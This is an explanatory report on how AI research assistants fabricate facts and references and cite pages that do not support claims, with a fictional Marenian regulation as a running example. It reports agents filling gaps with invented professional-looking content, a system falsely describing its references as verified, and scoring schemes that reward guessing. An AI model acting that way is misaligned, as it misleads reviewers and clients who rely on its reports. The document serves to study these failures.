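# False facts and broken links in AI research assistants, and how well human review catches them

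## How research assistants turn a question into a cited report

An AI research assistant is a program that searches the web or a company's own files to answer a question, then writes an answer or a report with citations. A language model, which is trained on a very large body of text to produce new text, runs the searches and does the writing. Consultancies, law firms, accountants and government departments use these tools to draft documents for clients, courts, regulators and the public. Some statements in the drafts have no basis in the sources or in fact, which researchers call fabrication or hallucination. Some cited sources do not exist, others do not support the claim, and some links are broken. The usual safeguard is a person who reads the draft before it leaves the organisation, and the question is how many of these errors that person finds.

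Professional firms already use AI widely for research. The Management Consultancies Association's *UK Consultants Forecast Higher Growth* (2026), which reports a survey of the trade body's members, found that 76% of firms search for information and do research with AI, up 9% on the year before. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) covers a broader set of professions and found that 40% of organisations use generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Among the legal professionals who use it, 80% do legal research with it. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers. Neither survey shows how much of the output reaches clients.

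The tools do very different amounts of work. A search-augmented model runs one brief search and answers, usually within seconds, with a short text and some links. A deep research agent searches and reads over many rounds before it writes a long report. Google Cloud's documentation page *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* lists a normal running time of minutes and a limit of two hours. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared older versions of both kinds on the same 100 research questions. Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per question and OpenAI's gave 41, while the search-augmented models ranged from 3 to 24. Checking all 113 links at two minutes each would take nearly four hours.

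### From the request to the released document

Suppose a payments company wants to do business in Marenia, a fictional country of 300,000 people, and asks its consultants for a short briefing on a payment-data regulation that Marenia adopted last month. A junior consultant types the request into a deep research agent.

The agent first plans by breaking the request into smaller questions (what the regulation requires, whom it covers, when firms must comply), then turns each into search queries. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, treats planning and writing queries as separate stages because a good plan can still produce poor queries. In ChatGPT, the user can read and change the plan before the research begins (OpenAI, *Deep research in ChatGPT*). In Anthropic's system, a lead agent hands the sub-questions to several "subagents", which search at the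 same time. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how vague instructions from the lead agent left gaps and sent several subagents after the same material. A gap at this stage is hard to repair. If no query concerns exemptions from the Marenian regulation, the agent may never find any.

The assistant then runs a search. The search tool returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). *DeepPlanner* (2025) describes a system that returns ten results per search. Within a company, the search can cover documents, emails, chats and meeting transcripts. A high rank does not guarantee quality. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its agents kept choosing content farms, which mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, over academic papers and other more authoritative sources lower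 in the list. Giving the agents instructions about source quality helped.

The agent has to open a page in a separate action to read it. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) went through the logs of several agents step by step to find where they went wrong. One model took about 19,600 steps on four sets of test questions. Websites that block automated visitors stopped it 1,127 times, and missing pages stopped it 42 times. Agents also work from the snippets alone when nothing prevents them from opening the pages. On 100 hard browsing questions, Yu and colleagues recorded this 17 times for one model and 20 for another.

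Much of a long page is irrelevant to the question, and a model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, so the agent has to be selective. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* reads a document piece by piece, summarises whatever is relevant to the query, and returns the summaries instead of the page. This saves space, but the model that writes the Marenian briefing may never have seen the whole regulation, and a condition missing from the summary is unlikely to appear in the draft.

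The agent then writes the report, mixing retrieved and recalled content. Retrieved content is text that a search or a page visit returned during the task, and it has an address where someone else can read it. Recalled content is what the model learned in training, months or years earlier, and reproduces without a source. Much of it is correct, but a model that finished training last year learned nothing about a regulation from last month, and perhaps very little about Marenia. Zhang and colleagues give this limit on a model's knowledge as the reason for adding search.

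Shao (2025) points out in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that a model with web access still produces its text by predicting likely next words, so fabrications persist. Yu and colleagues found a common cause: the user asks for a certain structure, and the retrieved material does not cover one part of it. The agent then fills that part from memory or makes it up, in sentences that look like any others. This happened in 25 of 100 reports from one deep research agent and in 80 of 100 from another. A language model did the classifying, so these figures are rough, but the gap between the two agents is large.

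Some systems add citations as they write. Anthropic's system adds them afterwards, using a separate agent that receives the finished report and the documents and identifies where citations belong. If the model wrote a sentence from memory, the closest match among the documents may be a page that covers the same subject but doesn't support the sentence.

The draft then goes to a person. OpenAI tells business users in its guide *Deep research* (2025) to validate key claims and inspect the citations, then to check the citations again and remove sensitive information before sharing a report externally. Google Cloud also tells its customers to always verify citations. Both companies thus leave the last check to the customer. In the Marenian case, the junior consultant or a manager may do it, or each may assume that the other has. Any errors still in the briefing when it goes to the client are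 escaped errors.

### Five kinds of error, by the work it takes to find them

Suppose that the invented briefing contains this passage:

> Marenia adopted the Payment Data Regulation last month. The regulation requires foreign payment firms to keep customer records on servers in the country (link: finance ministry). Firms have twelve months to comply (link: central bank notice). A 2026 study by the Marenian Institute of Financial Law, *Data Localisation in Small Markets*, estimates the cost at 2% of revenue. About 140 foreign firms will have to change their systems.

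It reads well, and five things are wrong with it.

One click shows that the ministry link is dead. To find out why, Rao and colleagues look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive holds a copy, the link is stale, meaning the page existed but has since gone. If it holds none, they conclude that the page probably never existed and that the model made up the address. When a link is stale, the reviewer can read the page in the archive or look for it elsewhere on the ministry's site. A fabricated link gives no such lead, so the reviewer has to find out where the sentence citing it came from.

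When a research assistant cites a nonexistent study by institute, year and believable title, with no link, the reviewer has to search for it in a catalogue, a search engine or the institute's list of publications. Rao and colleagues counted only bad links, and they describe invented bibliographic entries as a separate failure that needs its own study. If the search finds nothing, the reviewer must infer that the work was never written. That inference is fairly safe for a court decision in a country with a complete public database, but not for a study from a small institute that puts few of its papers online.

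The central bank's notice is real, its link opens, and it covers the right regulation, but it gives firms six months, not the twelve stated in the briefing. This is an unsupported citation, and a reviewer can find it only by reading the notice and comparing it with the briefing's sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, applies three increasingly difficult tests to citations: whether the link works, whether the page is on the topic, and whether it supports the stated fact. Most citations in the study pass the first two tests, as the central bank's notice does, but far fewer pass the third. A quotation that does not appear on the cited page is also an unsupported citation.

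One link often has to support several sentences, which makes it more work to check. Onweller and colleagues' software treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, because models commonly cite this way. By that rule, the ministry link should support both the date of adoption and the duty to store records locally, so a reviewer who confirms only the storage duty has left the date unchecked.

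The figure of 140 firms is fabricated. Nobody has counted the firms. The reviewer has to notice that the sentence lacks a citation, which is easy to miss in a paragraph full of them, and then look for evidence without knowing where it might be. The number isn't round or large enough to arouse suspicion.

The last error is an omission. The regulation exempts firms with fewer than 5,000 customers in Marenia, and the client expects to have 2,000, but the passage doesn't mention the exemption. The reviewer could open every link, confirm every sentence and still pass the briefing. Only someone who reads the regulation itself or already knows the subject could find the omission. It is also the worst of the five errors for this client, because the company might rent servers in Marenia that it doesn't need.

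### What is different about company use

A member of the public who asks an assistant about Marenia can open the same public pages that the assistant opened, but in a company, part of the evidence is private. In a trial of Microsoft's workplace research agent on about 1,000 questions, 61.5% of answers cited at least one internal document, 58.5% a web page, 55.4% an email and 33.8% a meeting transcript (Anand, 2025, *Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). The agent draws on the files, emails, meetings and chats that its user has permission to see, according to Microsoft's *Researcher agent*. A colleague who reviews the draft may have different permissions and be unable to open some of the cited documents. An outside client can normally open none of the internal sources. With Google's *Deep Research Max*, a company can switch off web access and search only its own data, which leaves no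 public links to test.

Deadlines matter too, although the evidence on them is thin. Microsoft's pilot users told the company that research which used to take days now took minutes. Assistants save time on searching and writing, but a person still needs as long as before to read forty sources. *AI Is Accelerating Consulting and Introducing Risk*, a marketing page from LexisNexis, which sells research tools, cites an industry report in which 54% of consultants admitted to using AI tools without approval, often because of deadlines and demands for efficiency. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) reports that 34% of 1,816 surveyed professionals in law, tax, compliance and related fields use tools that their organisation has not sanctioned. Even at the lower figure, many drafts will reach a reviewer who does not know that an assistant wrote them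 and so has no particular reason to suspect an invented source.

Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the document. A lawyer signs the court filing, or a partner approves the client report, often without having seen any of the searches. Readers take the signature and the firm's name as a sign that someone has checked the work, which is part of what they pay for. Shaun Cremins, an independent consultant, told Raconteur, a business magazine, that AI with proper human oversight differs from "AI as a shortcut that carries a prestigious logo on the cover". Tamzen Isacsson, chief executive of the Management Consultancies Association, told the magazine that firms combine AI with human expertise to keep their work accurate and credible. That may well be normal practice, but some of the association's largest members have released reports with invented references.

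## Why models invent facts about obscure and recent subjects

The model made up the study cited in the Marenian briefing and the count of 140 firms because it had nothing to recall about either. Models rarely do this with famous facts. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Three models answering without a web search also gave three different titles for his dissertation. One gave the believable but wrong "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", when the real title is "Probabilistic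 and on-line methods in machine learning".

### Facts that appear once in the training text

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will produce false statements even when every statement in its training text is true, and they estimate how many.

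The estimate concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help anyone guess the next. For such facts, the base model's error rate is at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text helps predict a model's errors, because it indicates how much the model hasn't seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species so far, there is about a one-in-five chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. In the same way, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday comes up only once,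 then about a fifth of further questions will be about people whose birthday never came up. For those people, the model can only guess one of 365 dates.

A base model can output "I don't know", but pretraining does little to encourage this, because it trains the model to imitate text, and text that mentions a birthday normally gives the date. Pretraining pushes models towards being "calibrated", which means that their probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A calibrated model will therefore give a date about as often as the training text does, whether or not it has seen the right one.

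Kalai and colleagues prove the result by turning the model into a classifier. They test it on a mix of half true statements and half random false ones, and count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They show that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test. The model can't tell true dates from false ones for the 20% of people who aren't in its training data, so it gets half of those statements wrong. Those errors make up 10% of the whole test, so the model's error rate when it writes is at least about 20%.

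The full bound has some corrections. For a training set of N questions with their answers, it is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. If there are 100 million birthday examples and 20 million of them are about people who appear once, s is 0.2. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model has a minimum error rate of about 18%. With a million examples and the same s, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the minimum falls to about 8%.

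Some of the assumptions fit business research badly. The facts must be independent of each other and impossible to infer, but a compliance deadline is partly predictable because many laws allow six, twelve or twenty-four months. There must also be many possible wrong answers. For a yes-or-no question, W is 1, the second term is 2, and this bound gives no minimum error rate. Finally, users' questions must resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. But people who ask mostly about famous subjects will see fewer errors than the bound suggests, while consultants who ask about Marenia will see more.

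For finished products, the bound's most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. Post-training can move a model away from calibration, so the bound explains where fabrications come from but doesn't predict how many a commercial assistant will produce. Hallucination is inevitable only for base models that fit their training text well. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that it is always inevitable, using the example of a program that makes no errors because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know".

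*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, made an earlier version of the argument. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that paper's bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. Kalai and Vempala avoid this with a further assumption about probabilities. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, shows more generally that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This supports the general idea but gives no error rate. The 20% in the birthday example is best read as an illustration of why rare facts are risky.

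### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Developers compare models on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores slightly higher on average than "I don't know". If two models know exactly the same facts, the one that always guesses will rank above the one that admits uncertainty.

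Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

Their remedy is to take off points for errors and to tell the model so in the instructions. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is:

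p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't fit its own formula.) If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

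The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows which behaviour scores best. Kalai and colleagues didn't train one model with penalties and another without them to see how much the scoring matters in practice. The remedy also requires a model to estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right. The right threshold depends on the use. Someone brainstorming ideas may be happy with a 50% threshold, where an error loses as many points as a correct answer earns. For a number in a client report, 90% seems more sensible, and each error then loses 9 points. A general-purpose assistant serves both users, and normally neither has told it how much an error would matter.

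The user's request can also encourage guessing. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models questions from four academic fields, with and without a request for references. Naser's software found no formal citations in the 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't request them. When prompts did, the models supplied tens of thousands, many of them fabricated. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) examined 36 academic-style documents from four AI systems and found more invalid references where the prompt set stricter citation requirements. Looser prompts more often led to unsupported claims with no citation. A sample of 36 documents is weak evidence, but the result fits the exam comparison, since an instruction to "cite at least ten studies" doesn't allow a blank answer. Dropping the instruction may replace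 fabricated references with fabricated statements, which are harder for a reviewer to spot.

### Events after the training cutoff

A model's pretraining text ends on some date, called the training cutoff, but people use the model for months or years afterwards. Marenia's month-old regulation falls after the cutoff, so more training on older text wouldn't help.

The model can still write a fluent summary, because its training data included many similar laws. A payment regulation usually has a rule on data, a deadline and a supervising authority, so a made-up account of the Marenian one will have them too. Some of the details may be right by luck. The model has no list of the documents it learned from, so it can't check whether the Payment Data Regulation was among them. It continues the text with whatever is likely, such as a deadline of twelve months.

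Sometimes the model recalls a real but outdated fact. If Marenia had an older payments law, the model may describe it as the current law. This error is harder to catch than a pure invention, because a reviewer who searches for the claim may find several genuine pages that support it, all written before last month.

Facts from shortly before the training cutoff are also risky, since people have had little time to write about them. Naser tested this by asking for "recent and influential" references in some prompts and "seminal and foundational" ones in others. The models fabricated 74.1% of the recent references and 55.0% of the seminal ones. Both figures are well above the 42% for all citations in the study, so they must come from a different subset, which makes the levels hard to interpret. The direction is clearer, since all ten models fabricated a larger share of the recent references,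 by between 12 and 24 percentage points.

Searching helps, but in many chat assistants the model decides for each question whether to search. Nothing in the question "What does Marenia's Payment Data Regulation require?" shows that the answer is newer than the training text. To decide to search, the model has to treat its recall as unreliable, which is the same judgement it gets wrong when it guesses a birthday. It is therefore especially likely to answer from memory when a familiar-looking question is about a law that changed last month. Users can avoid this by telling the assistant to search or by choosing a deep research agent.

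Even then, the search may find nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about scoring also applies to models with search, because a guess still scores better than a blank answer when the search fails. The gap-filling that Yu and colleagues found is consistent with this argument.

### How to read a rate of guessing

A tester can express wrong guesses as a share of all questions, or as a share of only those the model failed to answer correctly. The second figure shows how often a model guesses instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer. A rate of 60% means it answered 60% of those questions wrongly and declined the other 40%.

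This rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 20. It gives 12 wrong answers. Another model answers only 30 correctly and guesses wrongly on 20% of the other 70. It gives 14 wrong answers, more than the first model, even though its rate is a third as high. A model could also reach a rate of zero by declining every question, which would make it useless.

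On obscure subjects, however, the two measures are nearly equal. If the first model knew the answers to only 2 of 100 questions about Marenian law and kept guessing at the same rate, it would give about 59 wrong answers. The rate of guessing is therefore a poor guide to an assistant's reliability in general, but a better guide to its reliability when a consultant asks about a subject hardly anyone has written about.

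### References to well-known and little-known work

References are a convenient test of a model's memory because anyone can check in a public index whether a work exists. In a 2025 study in *JMIR Mental Health*, Linardon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on mental disorders that the public knows to varying degrees. The model fabricated nearly 20% of 176 references, according to a feature in Nature (2026). The rate was 6% for major depressive disorder and 28 to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, according to Naser's summary of the study.

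Geography also seems to matter. Naser describes a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues, who checked 3,451 citations from four models and found that more than 80% were fabricated when the prompt referred to lower-income countries. In economics, Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's references became less reliable as the prompts became more specialised. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites an experiment by Volk and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT fabricated only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad, established consensus. These studies used different models and prompts, so the exact rates aren't comparable, but they all suggest that models fabricate more when the subject is obscure, as a new regulation in a country of 300,000 people is.

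How often a paper has been cited should matter too, since each citation is another chance for its title to appear in the training text. Naser's data fit this. The references that turned out to be real had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, far more than most academic papers receive.

This makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, had the lowest fabrication rates in the study, at 11.4% and 23.3%. They also gave the fewest references, and the real ones had a median of over 1,000 citations. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 named less famous works, with medians of about 360 citations, and had fabrication rates of 47.2% and 56.8%. The OpenAI models may have done better partly by keeping to well-known works. Those works are useful for an overview of a large field, but they don't help a reader who needs the one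 study of data costs in Marenia.

### Fabricated references since 2023

The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and then tried to find all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Many of the fabricated references combined real authors with titles they never wrote.

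Progress since then has been uneven. In Naser's study, GPT-5-mini fabricated far fewer references than the older GPT-4o-mini (11.4% against 45.3%), but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (56.8% against 48.8%). These rates are probably a little too high, since a web search found that 8 of 75 references Naser's software had labelled as fabricated were real.

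Two pieces of research from autumn 2026 appear to disagree about how often current models invent references. In September, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* that 55.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference, almost exactly the share for GPT-3.5 three years earlier. On 28 November, Retraction Watch suggested in the headline of its *Weekend reads* (2026) that hallucinated references may be a thing of the past. The headline probably refers to a Nature news story, which UA.News summarises in *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. The Nature story is based on Queen and Zou's *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026).

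Topaz's team, based mainly at Columbia University, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models for the missing reference, including its title, authors, journal, year and an identifying number. The team searched four indexes of academic literature for each title. Across 24,518 responses, the share with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

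Claude Opus 4.8 came first partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, which is usually sensible for a model that can't look anything up. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of the time. A low fabrication rate can come from knowing more or from declining more often, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

Models often gave false details about real papers. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was correct in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the rest. The rarity argument probably explains this, because later papers repeat the first author's name whenever they cite a work as "Smith et al.", while the fifth author's name appears in far fewer places. Identifiers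 are even more arbitrary than names. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every detail, compared with 54.6% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to see which findings still held. One was Walters and Wilder's 55% fabrication rate. Given the original prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a reference, though some models still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the research, Turner (2026) describes the best current models' fabrication rate as at or approaching zero.

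Differences between the models explain part of the contradiction. Topaz's 55.4% is an average over systems from March 2023 to May 2026, including several small ones that few companies would choose for research. Queen and Zou fitted a trend over time and estimated its value for 30 September 2026. They also count a finding as "expired" once a fifth or less of the original effect remains. For a starting rate of 55%, that means 11% or less, and at 11% a long report would still contain several invented references. Turner's result for the newest models is much better than that, but a finding can count as expired without the rate falling so low.

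The tasks differ at least as much. A model writing a literature review can choose to cite famous works, but Topaz's models had to fill a particular gap in a specialised passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the team removed was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no real paper that quite fitted the gap. The team accepted any real paper, relevant or not, but a model trying to match the passage closely would have been more likely to invent one. Business requests are often like Topaz's task. A manager who asks for a source for the 2% cost estimate wants support for that particular sentence, not just a well-known paper on data regulation.

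Search may account for some of the rest. Topaz's team tested all its models without web access and warns that models with search might do better. Queen and Zou don't say in their summary whether their models could search. If they could, the near-zero rates show that new models with search rarely invent references, which is less surprising. If they couldn't, the models' memory has improved a great deal, at least for works that a general literature review cites.

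In either case, the good news applies least to obscure subjects. Queen and Zou list fabricated citations among the expired findings, but they class hallucinations in niche domains as only weakened. People also don't always use the newest models. Responding to the analysis, Topaz pointed out that fabricated references in scientific papers have become more common since 2023, probably because more people write with language models, including old ones. The manager who reviews the Marenian briefing may not know which model wrote it, or therefore whether to expect almost no invented references or one in three.

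A tool that takes its references only from a database avoids most of this problem. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, says that academic search tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers before they write. But those papers may not support the sentences that cite them.

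## Why working links often fail to support the claim

A research assistant that searches before it writes has real pages to cite, so most of its links open. When Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models, the leading ones gave working links at least 94% of the time, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The Marenian briefing contains this kind of error. It gives the deadline as twelve months, but the deadline in the central bank's notice is six. Such errors can enter at almost any point between the first search and the final edit.

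### Few results, old pages and partial reading

Research on a niche question can go wrong before the agent has read anything useful. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorts failed runs of deep research agents by the earliest step from which they could no longer recover. That step was choosing a search direction in about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, and in about 6% on GAIA, a set of more general tasks. An agent that starts by looking for Marenia's privacy law instead of its payments law will collect and cite real, readable pages about the wrong statute.

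Agents rely heavily on what they find first, so a bad start is hard to correct. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced which retrieved passages six agents used. The agents drew much less on later results than on early ones, even where the later results were more relevant. They also favoured information that many pages repeated over equally relevant information that appeared in few places. This preference is wrong for the Marenian client, because every news item may repeat the rule on local servers while only the regulation mentions the exemption.

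Another problem is that when a fact changes, pages with the old version usually stay online. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on questions about facts that had changed. The best, GPT-5.4, answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with search. To explain the failures of the two best models, the researchers checked whether the search had returned the evidence needed for the answer. They then asked the model again with only that evidence, and once more with the other retrieved pages added. If the model succeeded with the evidence alone but failed with all the pages, the other pages had misled it. This was the main cause of failure, so the models often found the right page but followed a different one.

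Choosing the newest page doesn't solve this. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, about the record for most Album of the Year awards, an outdated page names two people tied on four wins, and a page from 2026 names Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among artists. Similarly, an article from this week about a proposed amendment in Marenia is newer than the regulation but doesn't describe the law in force. Some of the researchers' answer keys were also faulty, and in about three-quarters of those, the correct answer had changed since the key was written.

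Even the right page may reach the model in an old or incomplete form. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues put unique codes into web pages they controlled, then asked AI search services about the pages to see which version each service had read. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored copies, including copies fetched for other users. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more, and they didn't show the age of the copy. None of the services read text that appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and xAI's read only the first half-megabyte of a page.

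A day's delay rarely matters for a regulation, unless the regulator corrects a notice that day. Missing text is probably the more common problem in business research. If the central bank's site uses a script to load its table of deadlines, the reviewer will see the table in a browser, but the assistant never received it. The amount of text the system passes to the model also matters. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a small model's citations supported its claims more often when it saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 (about 65 words).

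### Merged facts, filled gaps and late citations

Combining sources produces far more errors than summarising one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source deep research systems that divide work among several agents, and compared what each agent wrote with the text it had received. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the rate was 62% for an agent that summarised all the documents from a search, and 70.8% for the agent that turned such material into research notes. These mistakes include missing and incomplete citations as well as unsupported statements. A language model classified the sentences, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of the 50 sentences checked. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but classification errors alone are unlikely to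 explain such a large difference.

The wrong deadline in the Marenian briefing could easily have come from merging. Suppose the agent also read about a neighbouring country's law, which allows twelve months. A research note that combines the two laws might include the twelve-month deadline without saying which country it applies to. The agent that writes the report sees only the note, so it can't detect the mistake.

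Writing the final report adds more errors. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in finished reports began with the writing agent, and most of those were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model at every stage, citations supported only 7.1% of the claims that needed one, compared with 58.7% in AI-Q. TrajectoryKit also repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues improved AI-Q with either of two small changes: giving the writing agent excerpts from the sources instead of notes, or telling it not to use information without a citation. In a larger test, each change raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to about 70%.

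Sometimes the search finds no material for a part of the report that the user asked for, so the agent has nothing to merge. In Yu and colleagues' logs, agents filled such gaps from memory or made something up. The AI Agent Team at the electronics company OPPO found the same in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025). The team built a test called FINDER, with 100 research tasks and 419 checklist items. Seven experts wrote detailed requirements for each task, such as the report's length, scope and format. The team then derived DEFT, a list of 14 types of failure, from about 1,000 reports by various agents.

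The most common type of failure was invented content that looked professional, at 18.95%. Finding too little information made up 16.3% and failing to verify it 8.72%. These are shares of the failures, not of all claims. Invention and poor retrieval tended to occur together, as one would expect if agents invent material to fill gaps. The team calls the invention "strategic", but a finished report isn't enough to tell whether it was.

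The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a system that reported that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, a figure that isn't public. Another system described all 24 of its references as verified, although several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research. Reviewers should therefore give no weight to an assistant's statement that it has checked its sources.

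Some requests have no answer, and agents differ greatly in whether they recognise this. Zhan and colleagues changed a detail in 25 questions so that nothing could satisfy all the conditions, and ran each question twice. Google's Gemini agent correctly rejected none, and xAI's Grok rejected two. Agents from Qwen and Salesforce rejected 18 and 20, but they also failed all 25 questions that did have an answer. OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents were in between and did poorly on both kinds of question. The researchers chose questions likely to cause errors, so these results overstate how badly the agents do on ordinary work.

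A claim can also be correct and supported by one of the retrieved pages, but link to a different page. On the same difficult questions, this happened with 7% to 21% of claims, on top of the 10% to 15% that no retrieved page supported. One cause is that some systems write the sentence first and look for a citation afterwards. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that adding a few words to a passage can change which source a model cites. The model read five passages, correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

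This trick moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Training the model with rewards for correct answers made no clear difference. Khan and Bhuyan used small models and required exactly one citation per sentence, so commercial assistants may have quite different rates. However, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) reports the same behaviour in Command R+, a much larger model from Cohere.

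*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) also gives shared words as a reason why tools that add citations after writing cite poorly. Another reason it suggests is that these tools may look for a single page that supports the whole sentence. If a sentence combines facts from two pages, there may be no such page, and the nearest match will support only half of the sentence.

### Three tests on 14 models

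*Cited but Not Verified*, by Onweller and colleagues, measures the combined result of all these errors. The team gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from a pool of 130, which came from BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, a set of demanding research tasks. The models wrote reports in Markdown, a plain-text format with a fixed way of writing links. A parser then collected the links, split the text into sentences and matched each sentence with its citations. It used fixed rules instead of a language model so it would give the same result every time. Other software fetched the cited pages and tested the links, and LLM judges then applied the tests of relevance and support.

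The table ranks the models by its last column. Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B are open-source models.

| Model | Queries answered with valid citations | Links that worked | Pages on the topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
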